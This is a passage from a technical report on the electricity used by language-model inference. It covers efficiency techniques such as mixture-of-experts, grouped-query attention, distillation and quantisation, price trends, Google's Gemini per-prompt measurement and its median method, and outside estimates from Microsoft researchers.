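On a small device, the memory problem can outweigh the saving. For *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, on an NVIDIA Jetson computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. It used 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model with a similar number of active parameters, and ran 31% slower. On an Apple laptop with 16 gigabytes, it was only 10%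 slower. OLMoE filled the Jetson's entire memory, and the operating system had to compress some of the data to keep it running. The router was not the cause, since it took less than 9% of the computing time in the expert layers on the Jetson.

*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) reports a better result for OLMoE on mobile hardware, where its energy use was similar to that of much smaller dense models. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Even on the Jetson, OLMoE generated tokens about 50% faster than the dense Gemma-2-2B, which has well under half as many total parameters. Alfarizy and colleagues compared speed, memory and energy but not answer quality, so OLMoE may be a better model than the Llama-3.2-1B they compared it with.

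### Cheaper attention

In attention, the model computes a query for each new token, compares it with the stored key of every earlier token, and weights each stored value by how well its key matches. In the original design, multi-head attention, dozens of "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so groups of four cut the cache that holds them to a quarter of its size. Sliding-window attention stores keys and values for only the most recent few thousand tokens, so the cache stops growing once the text is longer than that.

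Letting attention heads share keys and values can save a lot of energy when a chip serves many users at once. In the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model serving 64 requests on an H100, reading the key-value cache took 55 of about 86 millijoules per token. Sharing keys and values within groups of four heads would reduce the total to about 45.

In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (August 2026), Chkir, Danish and colleagues measured the decode energy per token of four small models on an A100 as the prompt grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Their main result is for one request at a time, but they also ran batches of eight.

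| Model | Attention | Increase, one request | Increase, eight requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Multi-head | 18% | 146% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Multi-head | 17% | 145% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 4% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Grouped-query and sliding window | 3% | 39% |

Attention design affects energy use more in a real service than the single-request figures suggest, because a request that runs alone uses so much energy reading parameters that the energy used for the cache makes little difference. With eight requests at once and 1,800-token prompts, Phi-3 Mini used 1.44 joules per token and Mistral 7B used 0.76, although Mistral has almost twice as many parameters.

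The experiment has some weaknesses. Mistral's sliding window is 4,096 tokens, longer than any text in the test, so it cannot have saved anything, and the benefit most likely came from grouped queries. The measurements also vary between experiments. Gemma used 2.33 joules per token in one test and 3.67 in another with the same prompt length and a single request. That gap is far larger than the 3–4% increases in the table, so those increases are indistinguishable from zero. Chkir and colleagues also concluded that a model's size sets its basic energy use, but in the second test Gemma, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral were within 7% of one another, although their sizes range from about 2.6 to 7 billion parameters.

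### Distillation and better training

Developers can also make a small model as good as an older, larger one. In distillation, a large model produces the training material for a small one. The small model may learn from the large model's answers or from the probabilities the large model gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that appears in the text. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that it had trained on reasoning written out by its 671-billion-parameter model R1.

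Longer training on more text has a similar effect. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion. DeepMind used about the same amount of computation to train both models, but trained Chinchilla on roughly four times as much text. Chinchilla needs about a quarter of the arithmetic per token.

Distillation uses energy to run the large model that writes the training examples, and a heavily trained small model can need as much training energy as a larger one. Measurements of inference leave out this energy. The training energy per answer is probably small for a service that answers billions of requests, but it might not be for a model with few users.

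Quantised models should also be compared at equal quality, because rounding the parameters lowers accuracy somewhat. In tests on several models, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and that each of the two halvings lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On the graduate-level questions, a model with 14 billion parameters at 4 bits scored 49.0%, and one with 4 billion at 16 bits scored 48.5%. The first model's parameters take up about 7 gigabytes and the second's about 8, so at that level of quality, using more parameters with fewer bits saved little memory.

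### Intelligence per Watt

To measure improvements in models and chips together, Saad-Falcon and colleagues defined intelligence per watt as a model's average accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. They tested models on 500,000 questions from real ChatGPT conversations, 500,000 reasoning problems, and about 38,500 questions from two standard knowledge tests. A chat answer counted as correct if a judging model rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen 3 235B. They studied "local" models, which have at most 20 billion active parameters and can run on a personal computer, and ran one question at a time.

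The comparison pairs each year's best local model with that year's best local chip. The table gives accuracy per watt in percentage points, so dividing the accuracy by that figure gives the power in watts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Chip | Quadro RTX 6000 | RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Implied power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |
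| Accuracy per watt | 0.079 | 0.180 | 0.418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, or about 2.3-fold a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better accelerators. The 3.1 is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the 1.7 is the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts, so neither factor is a reduction in energy per token.

### What accuracy per watt leaves out

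Accuracy per watt suits a device that cannot get rid of much heat, such as a thin laptop, because its limit is power. It is a poor guide to electricity use because it ignores how long the answer takes. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the open model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 tasks in a computer terminal, ranking the hardware by accuracy per watt gave the opposite order from ranking it by accuracy per joule.

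| | Eight H100s | Apple M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Time per query | 2.0 s | 22.3 s |
| Accuracy per watt, in percentage points | 0.034 | 0.127 |
| Energy per query | 2,300 J | 6,580 J |

The Apple chip is 3.7 times better per watt but uses 2.9 times as much energy per query. The paper therefore also reports accuracy per joule, which rose 18-fold over 16 months. The paper attributes a factor of 3.1 to models and 5.9 to accelerators. If the model factor is again the rise in accuracy, energy per query fell by a factor of about 5.9. Some of that reduction may come from the models rather than the accelerators, since gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active parameters and Mixtral has 12.9 billion.

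Accuracy divided by energy, like accuracy divided by power, is a flawed measure of efficiency because accuracy is not an amount of work. An increase from 23% to 71% counts as a threefold gain, but an increase from 71% to 100% counts as only a 1.4-fold gain. The gain also depends on the test. Between April 2024 and August 2025, the best local models' success rate rose 2.8-fold on chat questions and 1.7-fold on reasoning problems. Either ratio would equal the electricity saving only if the old model needed that many times more energy to reach the new model's score, which nobody measured.

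The study's conditions also differ from those in a data centre. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 64 questions at a time on a B200, Qwen 3 8B used 548 joules per question, compared with 6,449 without batching. Batching improved accuracy per joule by 11 to 12 times for the two dense models and almost 20 times for gpt-oss-120b, so the gap between old and new designs could be wider in a busy service than in these tests.

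### Training computation and parameter counts

Longer records exist for quantities related to inference energy. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to threefold. The figure covers only the computation used once, in training, though people often quote it as if it applied to inference too.

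How much of the 2.8-fold yearly saving in training computation carries over to inference depends on how developers achieved it. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, while inference computation per token depends only on the active parameters. If developers reached the old performance with a smaller model and the same amount of text, inference computation per token would also fall 2.8-fold a year. If they kept the model the same size and used less text, it would not change. Under a common rule of thumb, parameters grow with the square root of training computation, so inference computation per token would fall about 1.7-fold a year.

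Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" in late 2024 that tracks model size directly. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the number the model has. By their estimate, the highest density among open models doubles about every three and a half months, which is a nearly 11-fold increase each year.

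A model with a tenth of the parameters does not necessarily use a tenth of the energy, because the chip's constant power draw stays the same and the cache does not shrink in proportion. Total parameters are also a poor guide to the energy use of a mixture-of-experts model. The trend also follows the best score per parameter at each date on well-known tests, and developers can tune small models to do well on those tests without making them equally good at other tasks.

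### Token prices

Prices are the most plentiful indirect evidence because companies publish them for nearly every model. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reports that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and score levels, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given score fell more slowly, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole test, so a model that writes more tokens to reach the same score counts as more expensive. They also used many more models, and their data begin after the first rush of price cuts. The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year. "Best value" models are those that no earlier model had beaten on both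 price and score.

| Models included | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best value, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Best value, open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Best value, open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Every open model, after removing cheaper hardware | 0.85 | 1.9 |

Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the faster price fall for all models to shrinking profit margins. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that open models' prices fell by less. After subtracting the gain from cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining fall of about threefold a year to algorithms. The last row shows how much this result depends on choosing the best models. Across all open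 models, the price of a given science score rose slightly after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, although the uncertainty range includes a fall.

The threefold figure is an upper limit on what model design contributed, since it also includes better serving software and fuller batches. Gundlach and colleagues note that it resembles the 3.1-fold gain in *Intelligence per Watt*, but that gain took two years and consists entirely of higher accuracy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the 3.2-fold figure for science questions as agreeing with the rate for training. The figure's 90% interval, 1.5 to 6.8, also includes the 1.7-fold rate implied by the square-root rule.

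Prices are also a weak guide to energy per token because electricity is a small part of them. Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token for conversation on a B200, which comes to 0.042 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or about 0.4 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In August 2025, the marketplace OpenRouter listed the model at 45 cents per million output tokens. Even if the rest of the data centre doubled the electricity used, electricity would be only about 2% of that price. A provider could halve its price by accepting a lower margin or paying less for chips, without changing its energy per token.

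### Users who move to newer models

Comparisons at equal quality assume that users still want the old quality. Many switch to the newest model as soon as it appears, so they don't get the saving. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. Newer models are often larger, and reasoning models write much longer answers. When the researchers held the cost of running the test constant, the scores of the best-value models on the science questions improved only about half as fast.

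Suppose the best model uses 3 joules per answer this year. Next year a new model matches its quality with 1 joule, while the new best model uses 9. If a quarter of users switch to the new best model and the rest keep the old quality, the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3 joules, the same as this year. Energy per answer at equal quality has fallen by two-thirds, but the average hasn't changed because some users switched to a better model that uses more energy.

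In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked prices within tiers of the market and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Prices in these tiers therefore fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year, much more slowly than the price for a fixed score, probably because the models in each tier kept improving.

Some users don't need the best model and can switch to a cheaper one once it is good enough for tasks such as sorting customer emails or translating product descriptions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of ChatGPT requests are for practical guidance, information or help with writing, which small models often handle well. They simulated a day of 80 million questions, sending the easier ones to small models on Apple computers and the rest to Qwen 3 235B in a data centre. A system that chose the right model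 80% of the time used 64% less energy than sending every question to the large model. The simulation ran only 16 questions at a time on the data-centre chip, so a service with larger batches would save less.

An operator that chooses which model answers each query can lower its energy per query even while its best model gets larger. Its energy records then combine the savings at equal quality with the effect of changes in which models people use. Google's estimate that model changes cut the energy of a typical Gemini prompt 23-fold in a year also combines the two.

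## Measurements inside a running service: Google's Gemini

Only the operator of a public chatbot can measure how much electricity an answer takes in practice. Laboratory tests run one model on a machine that is kept busy, whereas a public service has quiet hours, spare machines and a mix of models that changes from month to month. In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues at Google published such a measurement for Gemini Apps, the company's chatbot service. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, down from 33 times as much a year earlier.

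### From power meters to prompts

Elsworth and colleagues listed every language model behind Gemini Apps, including those that classify and route prompts, and matched each model to the machines running it. Each machine consisted of one host computer, with its ordinary processors and memory, and the accelerators attached to it. The researchers used power supply readings to measure the electricity that the host and accelerators drew. They used Google's records to find how many hours each machine spent on a model and how many of those hours it sat idle. For each model, they added up the energy over a day or longer, multiplied it by the PUE and divided by the number of prompts.

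The table shows the calculation for an invented machine, with numbers chosen to reproduce Google's result. The machine serves one model for 24 hours and draws 5 kilowatts on average, or 120 kWh in total. It is idle for 4 of those hours, when it draws 2.5 kilowatts. The accelerators take 70% of the power, the PUE is 1.09, and the machine processes 545,000 prompts in the day.

| Component | Calculation | Energy in a day | Energy per prompt |
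|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 70% of (120 − 10) | 77 kWh | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory at work | 30% of (120 − 10) | 33 kWh | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle time | 4 hours × 2.5 kW | 10 kWh | 0.02 Wh |
| Data-centre overhead | 9% of 120 | 10.8 kWh | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 120 × 1.09 | 130.8 kWh | 0.24 Wh |

This method's readings already reflect how busy the machines were, so nobody has to guess a batch size or utilisation rate. An outsider who starts from a chip's rated power has to assume both.

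Elsworth and colleagues left the networks inside the data centre out of the count, judging them negligible for a text prompt. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that they published no upper bound. Mytton also asks whether the figures cover sites that other companies run for Google, such as its London cloud region.

### Why a narrower count gives 0.10 Wh

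Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh per prompt by imitating the usual laboratory method. They counted only the energy used by active accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, because benchmarks normally run on heavily used machines. They also list the other components for those data centres, so the effect of each restriction can be calculated separately.

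| Energy per prompt, May 2025 | All data centres | Most efficient 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

Counting only the accelerators lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. Counting only the best sites as well lowers it to 0.10 Wh, a further factor of 1.4. Even at those sites, a prompt used about 0.17 Wh with all the equipment included, so 0.10 Wh understates the electricity behind a Gemini answer. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Google's explanation of the study, call the 0.10 Wh figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

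The gap between the best sites and the rest is also a rough measure of how much energy Google could still save. If every site had matched the best tenth, the median prompt would have used about 30% less energy. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the difference to fuller machines. But they picked the best sites by energy per prompt, so those sites may also have had newer chips or shorter prompts.

The narrow figure for Gemini's median prompt equals 360 joules of accelerator energy. That is roughly four times the 95 or so joules of GPU energy that Chung and colleagues measured for an average chat answer from Qwen 3 32B, an efficient open model, under good conditions on a full B200. Google's own chart of published results includes two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt, and the Gemini figure is about a third of the lower one. Google's number is lower than most estimates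 from 2025, but the laboratory tests give no reason to think it impossibly low.

### The 33-fold fall

The 2025 paper gave only the ratio between the two years. Google published the starting point, 7.91 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024, in April 2026 in a chart in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026).

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. Dividing 7.91 Wh by both factors gives 0.25 Wh, close to the 0.24 Wh they measured. They don't explain how they separated the two factors, and the two can't be fully separated. As they note, a smaller model lets an operator run larger batches within the same response time, so changing the model also fills the machines better.

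The paper lists many things that Google expected to have contributed to the 23-fold gain, including mixtures of experts, shorter number formats and small models distilled from large ones, but does not give the separate contribution of each. According to the paper, mixtures of experts cut computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100, but the tests of the Qwen 3 models showed that energy falls by less than that.

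Google doesn't report a separate factor for newer chips either. Vahdat and Dean mention hardware among the reasons for Google's gains, but the two reported factors, 23 and 1.4, multiply to about 32, which leaves room for at most another 10% or so after rounding. Any gain from newer TPUs must therefore be small or included in those two factors. Vahdat and colleagues report that Google's data centres delivered over six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as five years before, or about 43% more each year. If chips improved Gemini's efficiency at that pace and Google counted the gain under models, the models account for a factor of about 16. Ironwood probably contributed almost nothing, because it was only a month old when Google took the May 2025 measurement.

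Emissions from manufacturing the hardware also fell 36-fold per prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. If the emissions from making one machine stayed about the same, each prompt occupied a machine for about a thirty-sixth of the time. Energy per prompt fell slightly less than that, so the machines were drawing a little more power than before, and almost the whole saving came from getting through prompts faster.

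Cooling and power conversion contributed almost nothing. Google's fleet PUE was 1.09 in both 2024 and 2025, and removing all the overhead would save only 8%. Other operators have more overhead to cut but are cutting it slowly. The average PUE in Uptime Institute's annual survey was 1.56 in 2024 (Vahdat and colleagues) and 1.54 in 2025 (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). Uptime Institute reported 1.52 in 2026, a saving of 2.6% since 2024 at the average site.

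A 33-fold gain in one year is far larger than the other evidence would suggest. A new generation of chips saved about 35% in laboratory tests, and algorithms cut the price of a fixed test score about threefold a year. The pace also could not have lasted. If it had continued until December 2026, the median prompt would use about 3.4 joules, enough for only 23 tokens from Qwen 3 32B on a full B200. The gain between May 2024 and May 2025 was not an ordinary year's progress, and the way Google calculates its median suggests an explanation.

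### How Google calculates the median

An ordinary median would require the energy of each prompt, but Google's meters record the energy of a machine that is working on many prompts at once. Elsworth and colleagues instead calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and counted prompts along the ranking until they reached half of the total. They report the average of the model at that point as the energy of the "median prompt".

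So the figure is one model's mean energy per prompt. It can jump when a modest number of prompts move from one model to another. Suppose a service has a large model that uses 5 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.2 Wh, and the large model's share of prompts falls from 55% to 45% over a year.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts on the 5 Wh model | 55% | 45% | |
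| Share of prompts on the 0.2 Wh model | 45% | 55% | |
| Median, by Google's method | 5 Wh | 0.2 Wh | 25 times lower |
| Mean | 2.84 Wh | 2.36 Wh | 17% lower |

If a tenth of the prompts moved from one model to the other, the service's electricity use would fall by 17%, even though neither model had become more efficient. If the number of prompts also grew by more than about 20%, electricity use would rise overall.

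The median can also stay the same despite a real gain. If engineers then cut the large model's energy from 5 Wh to 1 Wh, the mean would fall by another 76%, to 0.56 Wh, but the median would stay at 0.2 Wh.

Google has not said how many prompts moved to a different model between May 2024 and May 2025. Since it attributes a factor of 23 in the reduction to models, the median prompt was very probably served by a different model in each month. If nearly all prompts had moved from a model using 7.91 Wh to one using 0.24 Wh, the mean would have fallen about as far as the median. If only enough prompts moved to lower the median, the mean could have fallen by a small fraction. The published figures are consistent with either case.

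Elsworth and colleagues reported the median instead of the mean because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts either involve very many tokens or go to a model with few users, whose machines are mostly unused. Such outliers vary a lot over time, so the mean would change for reasons that have little to do with a typical user. That is a fair argument for publishing the median, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't publish the mean as well.

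### What the study leaves out

The paper includes no token counts, so the 33-fold fall is not a fall in energy per token. The 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules, would be 2.9 joules per token for a 300-token answer and 0.86 for a 1,000-token answer. The change in energy per token over the year is just as uncertain. It would be a 66-fold fall if the typical answer doubled in length, and about 16-fold if the length halved.

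Elsworth and colleagues also do not name the models, so readers cannot check how good the answers were in each month, as a comparison at equal quality requires. Vahdat and Dean write that the responses improved over the period, but they give no scores for the two dates.

The missing mean matters more for estimating total electricity use. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, that asking Gemini to summarise dozens of books would probably take more energy than the median prompt. Suppose 5% of prompts were that heavy and used 10 Wh each, while the rest used 0.24 Wh. The mean would be about 0.73 Wh, three times the median, which would still be 0.24 Wh.

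Google also does not disclose the number of prompts, as Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out to Crownhart. At a hypothetical billion prompts a day, a mean of 0.24 Wh would come to 240 megawatt-hours a day, or a steady 10 megawatts, the power of a modest data centre. A mean ten times as high would require 100 megawatts, the power of a large one. Nothing in the study helps an outsider choose between these figures.

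The measurement also covers only text prompts in Gemini Apps. It excludes images and video, the models that other companies rent through Google's cloud, and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results.

### Carbon and water

Google announced that carbon emissions per prompt had fallen 44-fold and energy per prompt 33-fold. Most of the difference comes from its electricity purchases. The company calculates emissions from the power it contracts to buy, and by that method a kilowatt-hour caused 135 grams of carbon dioxide in 2023 and 94 grams in 2024. Based on the grids where its data centres are located, the figure fell only from 366 to 345 grams. On that basis, emissions from the electricity for one prompt would have fallen about 35-fold, and in May 2025 they would have been 0.083 grams instead of 0.023. Mytton thinks Google's method is justifiable for a worldwide fleet but would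 like to see both figures.

Elsworth and colleagues put the water used per prompt at 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. They multiplied the energy per prompt, without the overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average for the data centres concerned. That average was the same in 2023 and 2024, so the water figure adds no independent evidence of efficiency. It covers only the water that the data centres use themselves, not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

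### Critics and replies

Specialists mostly welcomed the study. Jae-Won Chung, whose benchmarks supply much of the laboratory evidence, called it "the most comprehensive analysis so far" in Crownhart's article. Luccioni was glad to have the data but said that letting a company choose what to disclose was no substitute for scoring all models by one standard, like the energy labels on appliances.

Google's water figure drew the sharpest criticism. PC Gamer's *They’re just hiding the critical information* takes its title from a remark made to The Verge by Shaolei Ren, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering who co-wrote one of the earlier estimates with which Google compared its own. Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt* reports his objection that Google compared its on-site water use alone with the highest totals in his study,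 which include the water used to generate electricity. He is right that the comparison is unequal, but this doesn't affect the energy measurement.

In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi criticises Google's use of the median. He argues that Google could easily have published the range and the average as well, and that a figure for one typical prompt draws attention away from the company's fast-growing total consumption, some of it caused by AI features that users never asked for. He also complains that Google's paper does not say in which direction the data are skewed. He overlooks its remark that a few prompts use disproportionate energy, so the mean is almost certainly above the median, which strengthens his main objection. His suggestion that Google left out video because the numbers would look bad is a guess about motives.

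Andy Masley, a blogger who has written at length in defence of chatbots' environmental record, took the other side in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, arguing that The Verge's coverage would reinforce a mistaken belief that prompting a chatbot adds noticeably to a person's water use. He and Joshi are largely answering different questions. Someone who types short questions into Gemini can reasonably use the median to judge the effect of one more question. Calculating how much Gemini adds to electricity demand requires the mean and the number of prompts, and Google has released neither.

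Google has answered little of this. It did not reply to The Verge's questions, according to *Google study directly measures electricity, water use and greenhouse emissions*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vahdat and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that generating electricity also uses water, but they repeated the five-drop figure without including that water. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* found in July 2026 that only Meta, among the large technology companies it compared, disclosed the water associated with its electricity.

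### OpenAI's and Mistral's figures

Two other AI companies published figures in the summer of 2025, and neither can be compared directly with Google's. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours", but he did not explain how he got the figure.

At face value, an average ChatGPT query used 1.4 times as much energy as a median Gemini prompt. But if Altman counted only the accelerators, applying Google's 1.7 ratio of total to accelerator energy would raise his figure to about 0.58 Wh, or 2.4 times Gemini's median. If "average" meant the mean, Gemini could use more energy per prompt than ChatGPT, since its mean might be well above 0.34 Wh. OpenAI has given no earlier figure calculated the same way, so the 0.34 Wh can't show a trend.

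The French company Mistral took a different approach in July 2025, assessing the whole life cycle of its model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French environmental agency. According to a summary by Elsworth and colleagues, Mistral reported that a 400-token reply from its assistant Le Chat caused 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide emissions and used 45 millilitres of water. Mistral's is the only one of the three disclosures that gives the length of the answer.

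Mistral's figure for carbon is more than thirty times Google's, and its figure for water about 170 times, but these ratios don't measure a difference in efficiency because Mistral's life-cycle assessment includes effects that Google left out. Converting emissions to energy also requires knowing the source of the electricity. Mistral's 1.14 grams would correspond to 12 Wh at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's figure for the power it buys, or to 3.3 Wh at 345 grams, the figure for Google's local grids. Some of the emissions come from making the hardware, so the energy use would be lower in both cases.

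Mistral also disclosed the footprint of creating its model, which Google and OpenAI did not. PC Gamer puts it at 20.4 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide and 281,000 cubic metres of water. About 18 billion 400-token replies would emit the same amount of carbon. For a service that answers billions of prompts a week, creating the model soon becomes a small share of the total footprint, but for a model with few users it could exceed the footprint of answering all their prompts.

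### No newer measurement in 2026

No large AI company appears to have published a newer measurement of energy per prompt in 2026. Vahdat and colleagues repeated the May 2025 figure in April, noting that it does not represent every prompt, may change as models and user behaviour change, and has not been independently verified. Google's web page *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, which cites the company's environmental report for 2026, still gives the 33-fold fall. Brandt's post announcing that report in June has no figure per prompt. In November, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) still used the same figure of five drops of water.

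Microsoft researchers published a paper on the subject in 2026, but it offers a method for estimating energy use from the outside rather than measuring the company's own service, according to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* notes that technology firms don't typically release such data and that no rule requires them to.

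The measurements of a large commercial chatbot therefore cover only two months, May 2024 and May 2025, and the second is a year and a half old.

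## Estimates built from specifications and benchmarks

Most companies that sell access to closed models, whose parameters are private, do not publish measurements like Google's. Outsiders estimating these models' energy use have to assume a model size, a type of chip, the power the server draws, the number of tokens the server produces each second and the data centre's overhead. Dividing power by tokens per second gives energy per token. The number of tokens per second is the hardest input to guess. Some estimators calculate it from the model's size and the chip's arithmetic speed, and others take it from benchmarks of open models they consider similar.

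### A worked estimate

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025, published in *Joule* in 2026), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft took the speed from benchmarks. To represent closed models such as GPT-4o, they used three open models with more than 200 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. The table applies their inputs to a 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B. The speed comes from an NVIDIA benchmark with 500-token prompts and is the combined output speed for all users.

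| Step | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | Eight H100s, 10.2 kW at most, drawing 70% of that | 7.14 kW |
| Speed | NVIDIA benchmark, 8-bit numbers, server full | 3,662 tokens a second |
| Energy per token | 7,140 ÷ 3,662 | 1.95 J |
| Energy per answer | 300 tokens | 585 J |
| With overhead | PUE of 1.21, the middle of their range of 1.05 to 1.40 | 708 J, or 0.20 Wh |

In a second benchmark in their data, the same model on the same kind of server, with prompts and answers of the same length, reached only 2,050 tokens a second. At that speed, the answer takes 0.35 Wh. Their own median for this model is 0.39 Wh, partly because they fitted a formula to all the benchmarks, and the server generates fewer tokens a second when answers are short relative to prompts.

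The same steps give about 0.14 Wh for Nemotron Ultra and 0.68 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest estimate, even though it is a mixture-of-experts model with about 37 billion active parameters and needs less than a tenth of Llama's arithmetic per token. In the benchmark, ten H100s running it generated only 1,300 tokens a second, probably because engineers had not yet tuned the serving software for it.

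To get a single figure, Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE and pooled the results for the three models. The median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.34 Wh. The 9% drop came from revising the estimate, not from any change in data centres. Sam Altman independently gave the same 0.34 Wh figure for ChatGPT.

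The range from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh mostly reflects differences in answer length, since the middle half of the assumed answers had between 129 and 618 tokens. It is not a margin of error for the true median, which could be outside the range if closed models are much larger or smaller than the three stand-ins.

Mean energy per query is higher than the median, as it almost certainly is for Gemini. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion such queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each. That includes an extra 31% for networking, spare machines and quiet hours. Without it, the mean is about 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times the median because a few very long answers pull it up.

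### Checking the estimates against measurements

Oviedo and colleagues compared their estimates with measurements from the ML.ENERGY benchmark and from Caravaca and colleagues, after adjusting the measurements to match H100 chips and 8-bit numbers.

| Model | Type of query | Estimated | Measured, after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Short | 0.09 Wh | 0.04 and 0.05 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Short | 0.39 Wh | 0.21 and 0.21 Wh |
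| Mixtral 8x22B | Short | 0.06 Wh | 0.11 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long | 10.6 Wh | 20.9 Wh |

The Llama estimates are about twice the measurements. A gap of roughly that size is expected, because most of the measurements cover only the GPUs, while the estimates cover the server and the building. The Mixtral estimate is lower than the measured value.

Oviedo and colleagues multiplied the 7.45 Wh measured for DeepSeek-R1 on B200 chips by 2.8 to get an H100 equivalent. This conversion is flawed because 2.8 is the B200's advantage in speed, and the B200 also draws more power. Using the median energy saving of 35% that Chung and colleagues measured, the equivalent would be about 11.5 Wh. That is close to the estimate, but partly by luck, since the measured answers averaged 11,287 tokens and the estimate assumed a median of 5,000.

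For open models of known size, the method is accurate to within a factor of about two. Oviedo and colleagues also conclude that some widely quoted figures overstate the energy of a query by 4 to 20 times. One of these figures is 1.72 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, measured without batching by AI Energy Score, a project of Hugging Face and Salesforce. The criticism is fair when someone applies such a figure to ChatGPT, but a company that runs its own model for a handful of users may use that much energy per query.

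### Longer answers and longer prompts

For reasoning models and agents, Oviedo and colleagues assumed answers about 15 times longer, with a median of 5,000 tokens. Median energy rose 13-fold to 3.91 Wh, and the middle half of the results ranged from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh.

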